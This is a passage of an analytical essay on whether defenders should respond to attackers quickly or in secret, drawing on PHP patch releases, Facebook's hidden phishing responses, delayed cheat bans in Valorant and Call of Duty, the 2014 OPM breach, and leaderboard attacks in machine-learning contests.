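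Five days later, the feared mass break-ins had not happened. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on 26 October that a research group in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but there was no known public report of a successful attack on a real organization. A security engineer at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to make the attack as easy as possible. One company withdrew its claim that a break-in at a European government agency was connected to PHP2Shell.

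*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the monitoring company GreyNoise, also reports far more attempts than successes. GreyNoise counted 209,276 attempts from 21 to 28 October. The first to succeed against its deliberately vulnerable machines came on 28 October, a week after the patch, and only one more succeeded that day.

The most likely explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Tsai relays the computer scientist Steve Bagley's argument that an attacker needs several requests to reach the same place on the server, which is much easier on an idle test machine than on a busy website. Making an exploit reliable is the fourth of Errata Security's steps, and it was still slowing attackers down in 2026. It may not slow them for long, since the firm Trail of Bits said it had a private exploit that worked under realistic conditions. Many sites had also patched or gone offline,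 and the available counts can't separate the effect of those precautions from the difficulty of the attack.

Some attackers had succeeded by then. On 25 October, researchers at the company Dream found traces of a campaign that had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to take full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries, apparently in the same campaign. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known victims in the first week is weak evidence that it had, because careful intruders can stay hidden for months and the precautions may have worked.

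### Ways to release a fix

**Monthly schedules.** Since 2003 Microsoft has released most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, so that customers can plan when to test and install them. A fix finished at a random point in the month therefore waits about 15 days on average. The wait is fairly safe if nobody else knows of the flaw. If attackers are already using it, Microsoft may release the fix early, as it did for SharePoint. Waiting becomes riskier as AI makes it easier for attackers to find the same flaw independently. Attackers also know from the schedule exactly when to have their comparison tools ready.

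**Quiet fixes.** Developers can release a fix without mentioning security, or disguise it among unrelated changes. Barth and colleagues showed how easily details surrounding a change can reveal it. Brumley and colleagues considered rewriting much of the program to hide the fix. However, a tool that compares what the code does rather than how it is written could still find a simply disguised fix, and heavier disguises might slow the program down. Errata Security added that users already complained about late and faulty patches, and that disguising the changes would make both problems worse. Customers who do not know that an update fixes a dangerous flaw also have less reason to install it promptly.

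**Embargoes.** An early warning gives manufacturers and distributors time to prepare fixes, so their customers don't have to wait for them once the flaw is public. Google, for example, tells makers of Android phones about flaws at least a month before it publishes them. But each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 100 vendors has a 1 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With ten vendors, it would be under 10 percent.

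An embargo also needs a rule for when to end it early. Lorenc defended Chainguard's decision by saying that the flaw was easy to find, that much was already public, and that other firms had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that those firms had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

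Barnes is right about the six hours. Chainguard's packages protected those who installed them, but gave attackers a fix to study while other distributors were still preparing theirs. Lorenc's first point is harder to dismiss. If a company can find a flaw overnight with a basic prompt, an attacker who hears the same rumour can too, and the embargo protects much less than its organizers think. That would have been a good reason to bring the release forward for everyone. There is little sign that Chainguard's early packages caused the attacks, since Amazon had seen attempts days before and several more that night.

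**Encrypted patches.** Brumley and colleagues proposed sending out a patch in encrypted form and publishing the key once most machines had downloaded it. The key is tiny, so everyone can receive it at almost the same moment, and nobody can study the patch before others can install it. Machines offline at that moment would still miss the key. The company would also be withholding a finished fix, which is hard to justify if a few attackers already have an exploit, and some users would resent having a patch they could not apply. The scheme would not have been enough for PHP either, because its distributors needed to read and build the code before sending anything to their users.

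**Automatic updates.** A browser that updates itself can protect most of its users within days, without each of them having to act. PHP fixes take longer to reach users because so many parties handle them along the way. A faulty automatic update can also reach everybody quickly. In July 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies therefore prefer to send an update to a small group first and watch for problems, but this is the staggered distribution that Brumley and colleagues warned about. A company can send urgent fixes to everyone at once and stagger the rest, though the urgent ones will have had less testing.

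Customers who install patches in a hurry face the same risk. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported on a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. But organizations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and rushed fixes can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

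**Honey-patches.** When an ordinary patch blocks an attack, the attacker learns that the machine is up to date and can move on to another flaw or another target. *From Patches to Honey-Patches* (Araujo, Hamlen and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way to hide this information. The patched server still checks for the attack, but when it detects one, it silently passes the connection to an isolated, unpatched copy of itself, where the attack succeeds. The defender can watch what the attacker does next and leave false documents for them to steal. The researchers built versions for three web servers, including Apache, and found that they slowed normal use very little.

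Even with a honey-patch, an attacker can compare the two versions of the program, find the flaw, and use it against people who have not updated, so the method protects its owner's secrets but not other users. It also works only where the patch can recognize an attack as it happens. An added length check can do this, but not every repair can. The server must remove real passwords and customers' data from the copy before the attacker reaches it. The operator also has to keep running software that attackers can take over, and a mistake in isolating the decoy could let them back into the real system.

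## Hidden and delayed responses at Facebook and in Valorant

A honey-patch lets an attacker believe an attack worked when it only reached a decoy. Companies that run a website or an online game can do something similar for millions of accounts, because they control what each account sees. By 2011 Facebook was hiding some responses to phishing from the phishers. Riot Games, which makes the online shooting game Valorant, delays some bans so that sellers of cheating software can't easily tell how their software was detected.

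### Facebook's four phases

Stein and colleagues divide the contest between Facebook and an attacker into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely:

1. **Attack.** The attack is under way and Facebook has not noticed it.
2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a filter.
3. **Defense.** The response is working and the attacker has not noticed.
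4. **Mutate.** The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response.

The attacker controls the Attack and Detect phases, and during them can do as much harm as their resources and the site's general rate limits allow. Facebook controls the Defense and Mutate phases, during which the attack no longer works. It tries to shorten the attacker's phases and lengthen its own until attacks are no longer profitable.

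Facebook cared about both responding quickly and hiding its response because each reduces the share of time in which an attacker makes money. In an invented example, the four phases last 6, 2, 1 and 3 hours, and the attacker makes money during the first two, which is 8 hours out of every 12, or 67 percent of the time. If Facebook halves the time it takes to detect the attack and respond, the share falls to 4 hours out of 8, or 50 percent. If it instead responds at the original speed but hides its response for 13 hours rather than one, the share falls to 8 hours out of 24, or 33 percent. Doing both reduces it to 4 hours out of 20, or 20 percent.

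When Facebook suspected an account of phishing, it hid the account's messages from everyone else, including the intended victims, but still showed them to the sender. A phisher who checked the account would find nothing wrong. A more careful phisher could message their own second account to see whether the message arrived. To keep its response hidden, Facebook would then have to recognize the second account and let the message through.

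The phisher can also notice that no passwords are coming in. If one message in 500 normally produces a password, a phisher who sends 1,000 messages will still get none about 14 percent of the time purely by luck. After 2,500 messages, the chance of that is below 1 percent. A large campaign can send that many in an hour, so this kind of concealment probably delays small or careless attackers longer.

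The paper includes a graph of one phishing attack that began with a few accounts and grew as people gave away their passwords. Facebook detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately, then improved its response while the attack continued. The number of messages fell as Facebook returned the stolen accounts to their owners. The graph supports responding quickly, but the paper gives no figures for how much longer a hidden response lasted than a visible one.

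Applying an unfinished response fits the company's preference, described earlier, for a rough filter today over a better one tomorrow. If false alarms grow with the number of people affected, the rough filter in that example also produces fewer of them, with 20 among 1,000 users compared with 1,000 among 100,000. Stein and colleagues add that attackers change their methods while engineers perfect a filter, so its training examples go out of date. The engineers could also spend that time on other attacks.

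Facebook also used evidence that took longer to collect. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, were ready within 15 milliseconds. Counting how many different people had posted a link required a whole day's posts and could take a day, but attackers found it harder to adapt to measures based on so much data. Facebook could also act on a link after delivering it. *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a set of slides, describes a system that routed clicks through Facebook, which could then warn users or block a site it had just identified as malicious.

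### Why Riot delays some bans

A game company can't hide a ban from the banned player, so it has to choose when to reveal that it has detected cheating. Valorant, developed by Riot, is a free game in which two teams of five shoot at each other. Cheating software can aim for the player or show opponents through walls, and its developers promise buyers that Riot can't detect it. Riot's anti-cheat program, Vanguard, runs on players' computers and looks for signs of such software.

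In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez, a data engineer on the Vanguard team, says that Riot often detects a cheater immediately but delays the ban. If Riot always banned cheaters at once, a cheat developer could change one part of the cheat, test it on a new account, and repeat until the account wasn't banned. Koskinas makes the same argument about blocking a cheat outright in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, a post from early 2025, because blocking also shows the developer immediately whether the cheat was detected.

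Suppose a cheat has 16 features, such as the way it loads into memory or the way it moves the mouse, and Vanguard detects exactly one of them. The cheat's developer can find that feature in four tests by halving the list of suspects each time. The four tests take 40 minutes if Riot bans detected accounts within 10 minutes, but 56 days if each ban takes 14 days.

But the developer can run the tests at the same time. They number the features from 0 to 15 and write each number in binary, using four digits. They then open four accounts, one for each digit, and each account uses the features that have a 1 in that position. If Vanguard detects feature 11, which is 1011 in binary, the results look like this:

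| Account | Features it uses | Result after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 8 to 15 | Banned |
| Second digit | 4 to 7 and 12 to 15 | Not banned |
| Third digit | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | Banned |
| Fourth digit | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | Banned |

Reading "banned" as 1 and "not banned" as 0 gives the number of the detected feature in binary. If none of the four accounts is banned, the detected feature must be feature 0, which none of them used. The developer gets the answer in 14 days instead of 56 and loses two accounts on average with either method.

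A delay is therefore more useful if accounts are expensive or bans are unpredictable. Suppose that Riot bans each detected account within the 14 days with a probability of one half. A detected account may then survive by chance, so the developer needs nine copies of each account, or 36 in total, to be 99 percent sure of identifying the feature in one round, whichever it is. The uncertainty also hurts Riot, because half of the cheaters it has detected keep playing beyond the 14 days.

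Thirty-six accounts cost very little in a free game, so Riot tries to identify the computer as well as the account. Chavez says Riot suspends new accounts belonging to earlier offenders, again after a delay. A developer who runs all the tests on one computer may then not know whether Riot banned an account for the feature or for the computer's history. According to Koskinas, these hardware bans keep a determined cheater out only for a while. Bans last longer in South Korea, where players must provide a national identity number, so a banned cheater has to buy a new identity.

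The calculation also works only if Vanguard detects a single feature. If it detected both features 3 and 8, the bans would be the same as in the table, and the developer would wrongly remove feature 11 and discover the mistake only when Riot banned the new version.

Companies can also wait and ban many detected accounts on the same day, in what players call a *ban wave*. Koskinas mentions a monthly wave against cheaters who use a separate device to read the computer's memory, a setup that can cost more than $1,000. Since a wave includes people who began cheating on different days, its date reveals little about when Riot first detected the cheat. But the cheat's developer can still see which test accounts weren't banned, so the coded tests still work.

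Ban waves can also hurt a cheat seller's business. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025) describes one in Call of Duty, the company's series of shooting games. A seller had come back online after weeks of downtime. Activision quickly detected the cheat and banned many of the seller's customers, which forced the seller offline again. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, won't say when it bans cheaters because the information could affect its security system.

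### What players lose in the meantime

While Riot waits, other players keep losing to people it already knows are cheating. Koskinas reports that in 2024, Riot's second-fastest year for banning cheaters, the median cheater completed six games before a ban. With five opponents in each game, that cheater could spoil games for up to 30 people. The median covers only the cheaters Riot caught.

It is also unclear how much of the wait was deliberate. Koskinas says six games is the fastest Riot can manage with current technology, while Chavez says the team doesn't want the number to be zero. The median combines the time needed to detect a cheat with the time Riot chose to wait, so it can't show whether the delays were too long.

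Riot responded to the harm with a refund system called Ranked Rollback. Chavez announced the plan in 2024, and Koskinas said the feature would arrive in the game's next update period in early 2025. When Riot bans a cheater, it returns the rating points that opponents lost in the cheater's games. Teammates who benefited by accident keep their points, but Riot bans players who deliberately teamed up with a cheater. Activision also refunds points in its ranked games. Refunds don't restore the time players lost, but they reduce *h*, the harm per day in the earlier comparison between acting now and waiting, and so make a longer delay easier to justify.

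Koskinas says that players who expect a ban within a few games have begun "ragehacking", or cheating as blatantly as possible while they can. By June 2026 Riot was removing most of these players almost instantly, using a system based only on their in-game performance (Koskinas, in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*). A cheat developer learns very little from an immediate ban for impossible aim, because anyone watching could see the cheating. Riot has a better reason to delay a ban for a hidden trace of one program, since the developer can learn much more from it.

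### A holiday without updates

Riot also has evidence that delay can be harmful. It stops releasing software, including new cheat detections, over the end-of-year holidays. During the break before Koskinas's early-2025 post, cheating rose in several regions, and cheaters briefly appeared in 10 percent of ranked games in Brazil. After Riot resumed updates, the share fell below 1 percent worldwide. From 10 to 13 January it banned almost seven accounts a minute, its highest sustained rate until then.

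Each game has ten players, so if cheaters are spread randomly among games, about 10 percent of games will include a cheater when only one player in 100 cheats.

The rise coincided almost exactly with the freeze, and Koskinas says cheat developers took advantage of the freeze. But players also have more free time during the holidays, and one break isn't enough to separate the two explanations. The most popular cheat in Brazil was a simple program that reads the screen and moves the mouse towards an opponent. It spread quickly and was easy to detect, so Brazil may have suffered more than most countries from a few weeks without new detections.

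The freeze stopped new detections, but Riot could still use the old ones to ban people. The freeze is therefore stronger evidence for updating quickly than for banning quickly. A company can add a detection today and wait two weeks to ban the first player it catches, which is roughly what Riot says it does. Cheat developers could also predict the freeze, so Riot now plans to prepare surprise updates for future breaks.

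### Making a cheater harmless

Activision has tried to avoid the choice between an early ban and letting a cheater spoil games. Its anti-cheat team, Ricochet, sometimes leaves a known cheater in the game but takes away the advantage. The company calls these measures mitigations. Activision (2022) was already using them to study cheaters while reducing the harm to everyone else, and Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes several:

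- *Cloaking* makes honest players invisible to the cheater.
- *Disarm* takes away the cheater's weapons.
- *Hallucinations* are decoy characters that only the cheater can see. They copy the movements of a real player and give cheating software the data it would expect from one.

Activision says cheaters stay "in the dark" while it collects information about their software before removing them. That can't be equally true of every measure, because a player whose gun disappears will quickly suspect something, while a decoy that moves like a person may be convincing for much longer.

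Hallucinations can also help Activision identify cheaters. It can probe a suspect by placing a decoy where an honest player couldn't know about it, then checking whether the suspect reacts. A cheat developer who learned to recognize decoys could program the cheat to ignore them, so Activision has to keep making them look real.

Activision dropped a mitigation called Quicksand, which slowed cheaters down and sometimes swapped their controls. It worked well in tests, but seeing an opponent move so slowly also distracted honest players. Another, called Splat, isn't hidden at all, and Activision (2023) was reluctant even to call it a mitigation because its effect is immediately obvious.

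### The case for faster bans

Activision has since put more emphasis on speed. Dot Esports reported in 2024 that the company wanted to ban cheaters within an hour. During a trial of Black Ops 6, a game in the Call of Duty series, Activision banned cheaters after about ten matches on the first weekend and five on the second. In the spring of 2025, the company said that new accounts that cheated lasted at most four matches on average.

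Activision reported still faster results for the trial of the next game, Black Ops 7, in October 2025. Pure Xbox's *Activision Lays Into Black Ops 7 Hackers* (2025) reproduces a statement that Ricochet stopped 97 percent of cheaters within 30 minutes of their first sign-in. By the end of the trial, Activision put the median detection time at three matches and said nearly 99 percent of matches had no cheaters. PC Gamer found the figures impressive "on the surface at least" but suggested readers might have doubts.

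Activision's *Ready for Launch* (November 2025) said that Ricochet would now remove players immediately for some cheats. It did not name them, because "Cheaters read these blogs, too." A cheat developer could still identify them by testing cheats, since an immediate removal reveals that a cheat was detected, which is the information Riot tries to withhold. The secrecy would still protect any detections that Activision does not act on immediately.

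A quick response is less risky when attackers can't easily change what the company detects. Activision's February *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026) explains how this applies to devices that sit between a controller and the game and correct the player's aim. Their makers can disguise the hardware and change its settings, so Ricochet looks for timing and precision that no human hand could produce. A device can avoid detection by aiming less perfectly, but then it helps the player less. Facebook also chose signals that attackers couldn't easily change.

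The available figures don't show whether Riot or Activision has the better policy. In June 2026 Riot found cheaters in about 0.7 percent of ranked PC matches across Valorant and League of Legends, close to the 1 percent implied by Activision's trial. But the games have different numbers of players, and both companies count only the cheaters they detect and judge their own work in posts meant to reassure customers. If Riot randomly assigned new detections to immediate or delayed bans and published how long the detections in each group kept working, outsiders could judge the effect of delaying bans. Facebook already had a tool for a similar purpose in 2011. It withheld a response from a small group of users so that engineers could compare them with everyone else.

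Speed also leaves less time to notice mistakes. Valve, which makes Counter-Strike 2, says that its anti-cheat system bans players automatically and permanently, and that it removes bans that turn out to be wrong. Valve doesn't say on its support page how long the system waits before banning a player. According to TechloMedia (2026), a newer part of the system, VAC Live, is designed to detect cheats during matches.

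In December 2025 Valve reversed a small number of mistaken bans. The following month, PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported complaints from many more people, including a co-designer of a map Valve had just added to the game. Some players suspected that an update had made VAC Live too aggressive, though it's impossible to tell from complaints alone how many of the people complaining were innocent. If a company waits a few days before acting on a new detection, it may discover that the detection is flagging the wrong people.

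### Should people know they are restricted?

In one respect, a hidden restriction is worse for an innocent person than a mistaken ban, because they can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Call of Duty players had long suspected that Activision put some of them in separate "shadow ban" matches. The company first properly acknowledged these matches in 2025, according to PCGamesN's *228,000 Call of Duty cheaters have been banned*. Activision keeps suspected cheaters apart while it investigates, then bans them or returns them to normal matches. These suspects make up less than 0.15 percent of players, but in a game with 10 million players, that could still be almost 15,000 people.

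European law now limits this kind of secrecy. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons if it restricts their content or suspends their account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. This applies even if the company only makes a post less visible without removing it. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction starts, and it must explain the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision.

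The article makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is aimed at spam from bots and fake accounts. The exception would probably cover advertisements for counterfeit watches posted from hundreds of fake accounts, and a platform could hide them without warning the advertiser. The article has no general exception for responses that work better in secret. A platform that hid phishing posts from everyone except the account that sent them might have to argue that phishing counts as commercial. If the account was stolen, its real owner also needs to know, and the platform would have to reach them through an address the phisher doesn't control.

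In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher, discovered that the social network X had made his account harder to find in searches without notifying him. He had posted criticism of a proposed EU law against child abuse material, and X later said its automated system had flagged a post by mistake. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated Article 17 by failing to give him a proper explanation in time. In a separate ruling under data protection law, the court ordered X to tell him more about the automated decision.

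It is less clear whether the article covers bans for cheating in games, because these bans concern the software a player runs rather than content the player posted. Even if it does, Riot could probably delay a ban, since the duty to explain a restriction begins only when the restriction takes effect. Activision's secret mitigations would be harder to defend, because they restrict players from the moment they begin.

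Some restrictions work even when attackers know about them. In December 2025 Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, announced that Vanguard would stop some players from starting Valorant until they updated their motherboard's firmware. On certain motherboards, a protection against memory-reading devices appeared to be on but failed to start properly. Vanguard shows affected players what to fix, and Mohamed says the message doesn't necessarily mean that Riot suspects them of cheating. Telling cheaters about the flaw does little harm on an updated machine, because the update fixes it.

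Activision also has evidence that openness can change players' behavior. In 2023 it began to warn people who used aim-correcting devices, and use of the devices fell by 59 percent within two weeks. By its count, 57 percent of the users it had detected didn't use one again. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2026), from June, reported that nearly two-thirds of players who returned to Black Ops 7 after a temporary ban for using these devices had stopped. Ordinary shops sell them, so some buyers may not have known that they were breaking the rules. However, Activision can count only the devices it detects, so a player who had learned to hide one would be counted as having stopped.

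## The 2014 intrusion at the US Office of Personnel Management

When Riot delays a ban, it can later give back the rating points that other players lost, but an organization that watches an intruder inside its network can't get stolen files back. In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, watched an intruder for more than two months and then removed them in one coordinated operation. It missed a second intruder, who later stole background checks covering 21.5 million people.

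The most detailed account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the committee's Republican staff. The committee's Democrats disagreed with parts of it and released their own memo the same day.

### Why watch an intruder?

An intruder who has been in a network for some time usually has several ways back in, such as stolen passwords and malware that contacts outside servers from a few machines. If the defender blocks one of those servers, the intruder notices the lost connection and can return by another route, with tools the defender doesn't recognize. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) warns federal agencies that advanced attackers who are detected may switch to new servers mid-campaign.

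The defender can instead watch quietly, list every machine and account the intruder uses, and then cut them all off at once. Suppose the intruder has five ways in, and on the first day the defender has a 60 percent chance of knowing about each one, independently of the others. The chance of knowing about all five, and so being able to remove the intruder completely, is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If two weeks of watching raises each chance to 95 percent, the chance of knowing about all five becomes 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

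Meanwhile, the intruder can keep stealing files and may open new ways in. The calculation also assumes that the defender's tools can detect all five. If they can't detect one of them, watching longer won't reveal it.

### Sixty-eight days

On 20 March 2014, US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had seen data leaving OPM's network. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site about computer crime, reports that the two agencies decided to monitor the intruder to gather counterintelligence. Jeff Wagner, OPM's head of IT security operations, saw a risk in removing an intruder too early, according to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*.

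OPM was badly equipped to monitor intruders. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) says the agency began logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only after the warning. Attackers had been in the network since at least July 2012, and nobody will ever know everything they took. The background investigation system held the files of people who had applied for security clearances, which can include their drug use, debts and mental health treatment.

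While OPM watched, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held these files. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), a witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses. Those details would help anyone trying to reach the background investigations.

On 7 May, a second intruder logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. OPM didn't notice as they installed malware and created a back door, a hidden way to return.

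OPM then saw the first intruder install keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. The administrators' passwords could have opened the databases, so OPM and the Department of Homeland Security quickly planned a removal, which OPM called the "Big Bang". They carried it out on 27 May, 68 days after the warning. It expelled the first intruder, and OPM was confident that it had worked. But the second intruder, who had entered 20 days earlier, remained in the network.

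### The thefts

The committee's timeline and Krebs on Security give these dates for what followed.

| Date | The second intruder's next steps |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2014 | Malware on a KeyPoint web server |
| June 2014 | A remote session with servers that supported background investigations, and probably first access to OPM's mainframe |
| July–August 2014 | Theft of the background investigation files |
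| December 2014 | Theft of 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data center that stored them for OPM |
| About 26 March 2015 | Theft of fingerprint data |

On 15 April 2015, a contractor on OPM's security team reported traffic to a web domain that combined the agency's initials with the word "security". Someone had registered the domain in April 2014 under the name Steve Rogers, the alter ego of the comic-book hero Captain America. By then, the second intruder had been in the network for 343 days.

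On 4 June, OPM announced the theft of the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. It announced the theft of the background files on 9 July. The 21.5 million people in those files included 5.6 million whose fingerprints were also stolen, according to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. Some people in the files had applied for government jobs in the mid-1980s and never got them, the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, told Dark Reading.

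Many people attribute the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government, though Chaffetz declined to name a country. The files could also expose people who weren't in them. The CIA did its own background checks, so an embassy employee who supposedly worked for the State Department but had no OPM file might be a spy. Krebs on Security cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing as a result.

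### Would an earlier removal have kept the second intruder out?

If OPM had carried out the Big Bang on 27 March, a week after the warning, it probably still would not have kept out the second intruder. It would have removed the first intruder's malware, but the second intruder entered in May with a working password from the contractor KeyPoint. That password would still have worked unless OPM had also reset the contractors' passwords, and even a reset might not have been enough if the attackers could steal the new ones from KeyPoint.

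The second operation also seems to have begun too early for OPM to have stopped it by acting quickly. The committee dates the first activity linked to the later thefts to December 2013, three months before the warning, though it doesn't specify the activity in its timeline. The second intruder logged in 20 days before the removal, so they weren't reacting to it.

The delay may also have helped the second intruder by giving the first one time to steal more documents. According to SecurityWeek, the House Oversight Committee concluded that the intrusions were likely connected and possibly coordinated, and its staff thought the second intruder may have used the documents that the first one stole. However, the theft was already under way when US-CERT called, so removing the first intruder a week later might have saved only a few documents.

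OPM played down the loss of the documents. In July 2014, after press reports of a breach, it said the attackers had taken no personal information, and it didn't mention that the stolen material was about the background investigation systems. On 22 April 2015, Donna Seymour, the agency's chief information officer, suggested to the committee that OPM's outdated technology might have helped it slightly. OPM had discovered the second intruder's traffic a week earlier.

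If the two intruders were working together, they could also have learned from the Big Bang itself. They would have seen that the first intruder had lost access and the second had not, and could have concluded that OPM didn't know about the KeyPoint login or the new back door. There is no direct evidence that they drew this conclusion, but the second intruder was contacting sensitive servers within weeks.

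### The missing second factor

Weak login protection explains the second intruder's entry better than the delay does. Nextgov reports that 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's network. The government had long required agencies to use two-factor authentication, in which a user also needs a second proof of identity, such as a smart card. If OPM had complied, a thief with only the KeyPoint password could not have logged in.

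The committee's report says that two-factor authentication for remote logins "would have precluded continued access by the intruder". ODNI agrees. Elsewhere, the report says more cautiously that OPM could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the theft if it had fully introduced the cards when it first learned what the hackers were after.

To keep the second intruder out, OPM would have needed two-factor authentication in place by 7 May, 48 days after the warning. It introduced this for remote logins in early 2015, and only in June 2016 did it tell the committee that it had finished doing so for all users. OPM might have managed remote logins in 48 days as an emergency measure, but following the rule years earlier would have been safer.

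Two-factor authentication also does little to stop an intruder who is already inside the network. Someone with a working back door doesn't need to log in again, which may be why fingerprint data was still leaving the network in late March 2015. Attackers who control a contractor's computer can sometimes wait for the contractor to log in and then use the open connection.

The Democrats put more of the blame on contractors. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the Republican report neglected the government's weak security requirements for companies like KeyPoint (House Oversight Democrats, *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM*, 2016). His objection is consistent with the point about two-factor authentication, since OPM could have required it for contractors' logins to its own network.

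Cummings also said that nobody, including the intelligence agencies, had detected the attackers until OPM did so with advanced tools it had deployed. He was defending Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz had repeatedly demanded. But his point also weakens the case for the long watch, because the logging that OPM added in March 2014 wasn't good enough to reveal the malware installed in May. Another month of watching with the same tools would probably not have exposed the second intruder.

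CBS News suggests that OPM missed the second intruder because all its attention was on the first. That may have contributed, but the agency also failed to find the second intruder in the ten months after the Big Bang, when the first was gone.

### Protecting the files while watching

Chaffetz argued that OPM could have prevented the theft by securing its data in March 2014 and then "pulling the plug" to protect the clearance database. Disconnecting the whole database would have protected the files from both intruders, but it would also have interrupted background checks across the government and shown the first intruder that OPM had detected the intrusion. Moving only the old files offline would have caused much less disruption. Chaffetz asked at a June 2015 hearing why OPM had kept so much old background data online (House Oversight Committee, *OPM Data Breach*, 2015).

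OPM could also have strengthened its logins without revealing that it was watching the intruder. Two-factor authentication was an overdue requirement for every agency, so an intruder who saw OPM introduce it could have attributed the change to that requirement, just as the Germans could attribute a sinking to a reconnaissance flight. A sudden reset of one administrator's password would have been far more suspicious.

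The earlier comparison between acting fast and waiting also suggests protecting the files first. With the clearance files within reach, each day of waiting could have done enormous harm, and OPM couldn't estimate how much because it didn't know who else was in the network. Moving the files or protecting the logins would have reduced that harm and made it safer to keep watching.

### What official guidance says now

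NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guide from the US government's standards institute, recommends that organizations balance the need to recover quickly against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. It acknowledges that these needs can conflict and doesn't specify how long to watch. The factors it suggests considering include how critical the affected systems are, what has happened to the data, who the attacker seems to be, how far the attack has progressed and whether the organization can recover.

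Several of these factors favored acting early at OPM. The files were among the most sensitive the government held, and nobody could make them secret again after a theft. The attacker's identity favored waiting, because a skilled spy is more likely than an ordinary criminal to have another way in and to change tactics when a defender reacts.

NIST also recommends tracking each incident so that the organization can change its strategy quickly. OPM did this reasonably well with the intruder it could see, and when the keystroke recorders appeared, it stopped watching and prepared to remove the intruder. OPM had no such signal for the second intruder. For detection, NIST recommends monitoring login attempts for stolen credentials and monitoring what outside service providers do on the organization's systems, which might have drawn attention to the KeyPoint account.

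CISA's playbook is clearer about who should monitor an intruder. It says that agencies with advanced defensive capabilities and staff might redirect an intruder to an isolated decoy system and study them there, or plant fake accounts and files that trigger an alarm when someone touches them. According to a SecurityWeek summary, the playbook also describes monitoring the attacker during containment as a step for advanced security teams with mature capabilities. OPM would have had trouble meeting that standard in 2014. It spent $7 million on cybersecurity that year, compared with $32 million at the Department of Education, according to the House report.

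Like a honey-patch, a convincing decoy could have given the first intruder false manuals instead of real ones, but OPM would have had to notice the second intruder before redirecting them.

For organizations ready to remove an intruder, CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced a web application for building a removal plan and a database of countermeasures matched to the attacker's actions. Such a plan is only as complete as the list of actions it is built from. In its playbook, CISA therefore tells agencies to look for signs that the attacker is responding to containment, and to keep monitoring for abnormal behavior after they reconnect their systems. These checks should look for activity like the remote session with OPM's background investigation servers in June 2014, within five weeks of the Big Bang.

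## Leaderboards in machine-learning contests

In a machine-learning contest, researchers can measure how much a participant learns from the leaderboard's responses and prove limits on it. OPM, by contrast, couldn't tell how much the second intruder had learned from the removal of the first.

In a typical contest, the organizer publishes a set of examples, such as photographs, and asks contestants to predict a label for each one, such as "good" or "bad". The organizer keeps the correct labels secret. Contestants can submit many entries, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The score reveals information about the hidden labels. If a contestant changes one answer and the score rises, the new answer is right. By changing one answer at a time, a contestant could work out every label that counts towards the score without ever looking at the photographs.

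Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, scores the public leaderboard on some of the hidden labels and keeps the rest for choosing the winners at the end. The prizes therefore don't depend on the public scores, which can still become misleading.

### Climbing by luck

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that improves a score without testing labels individually:

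1. Submit *k* entries filled with random answers.
2. Keep the entries that got more than half of the labels right.
3. For each example, choose the answer that most of the kept entries gave, and submit the result.

Suppose there are five hidden labels, and three random entries each got three right.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
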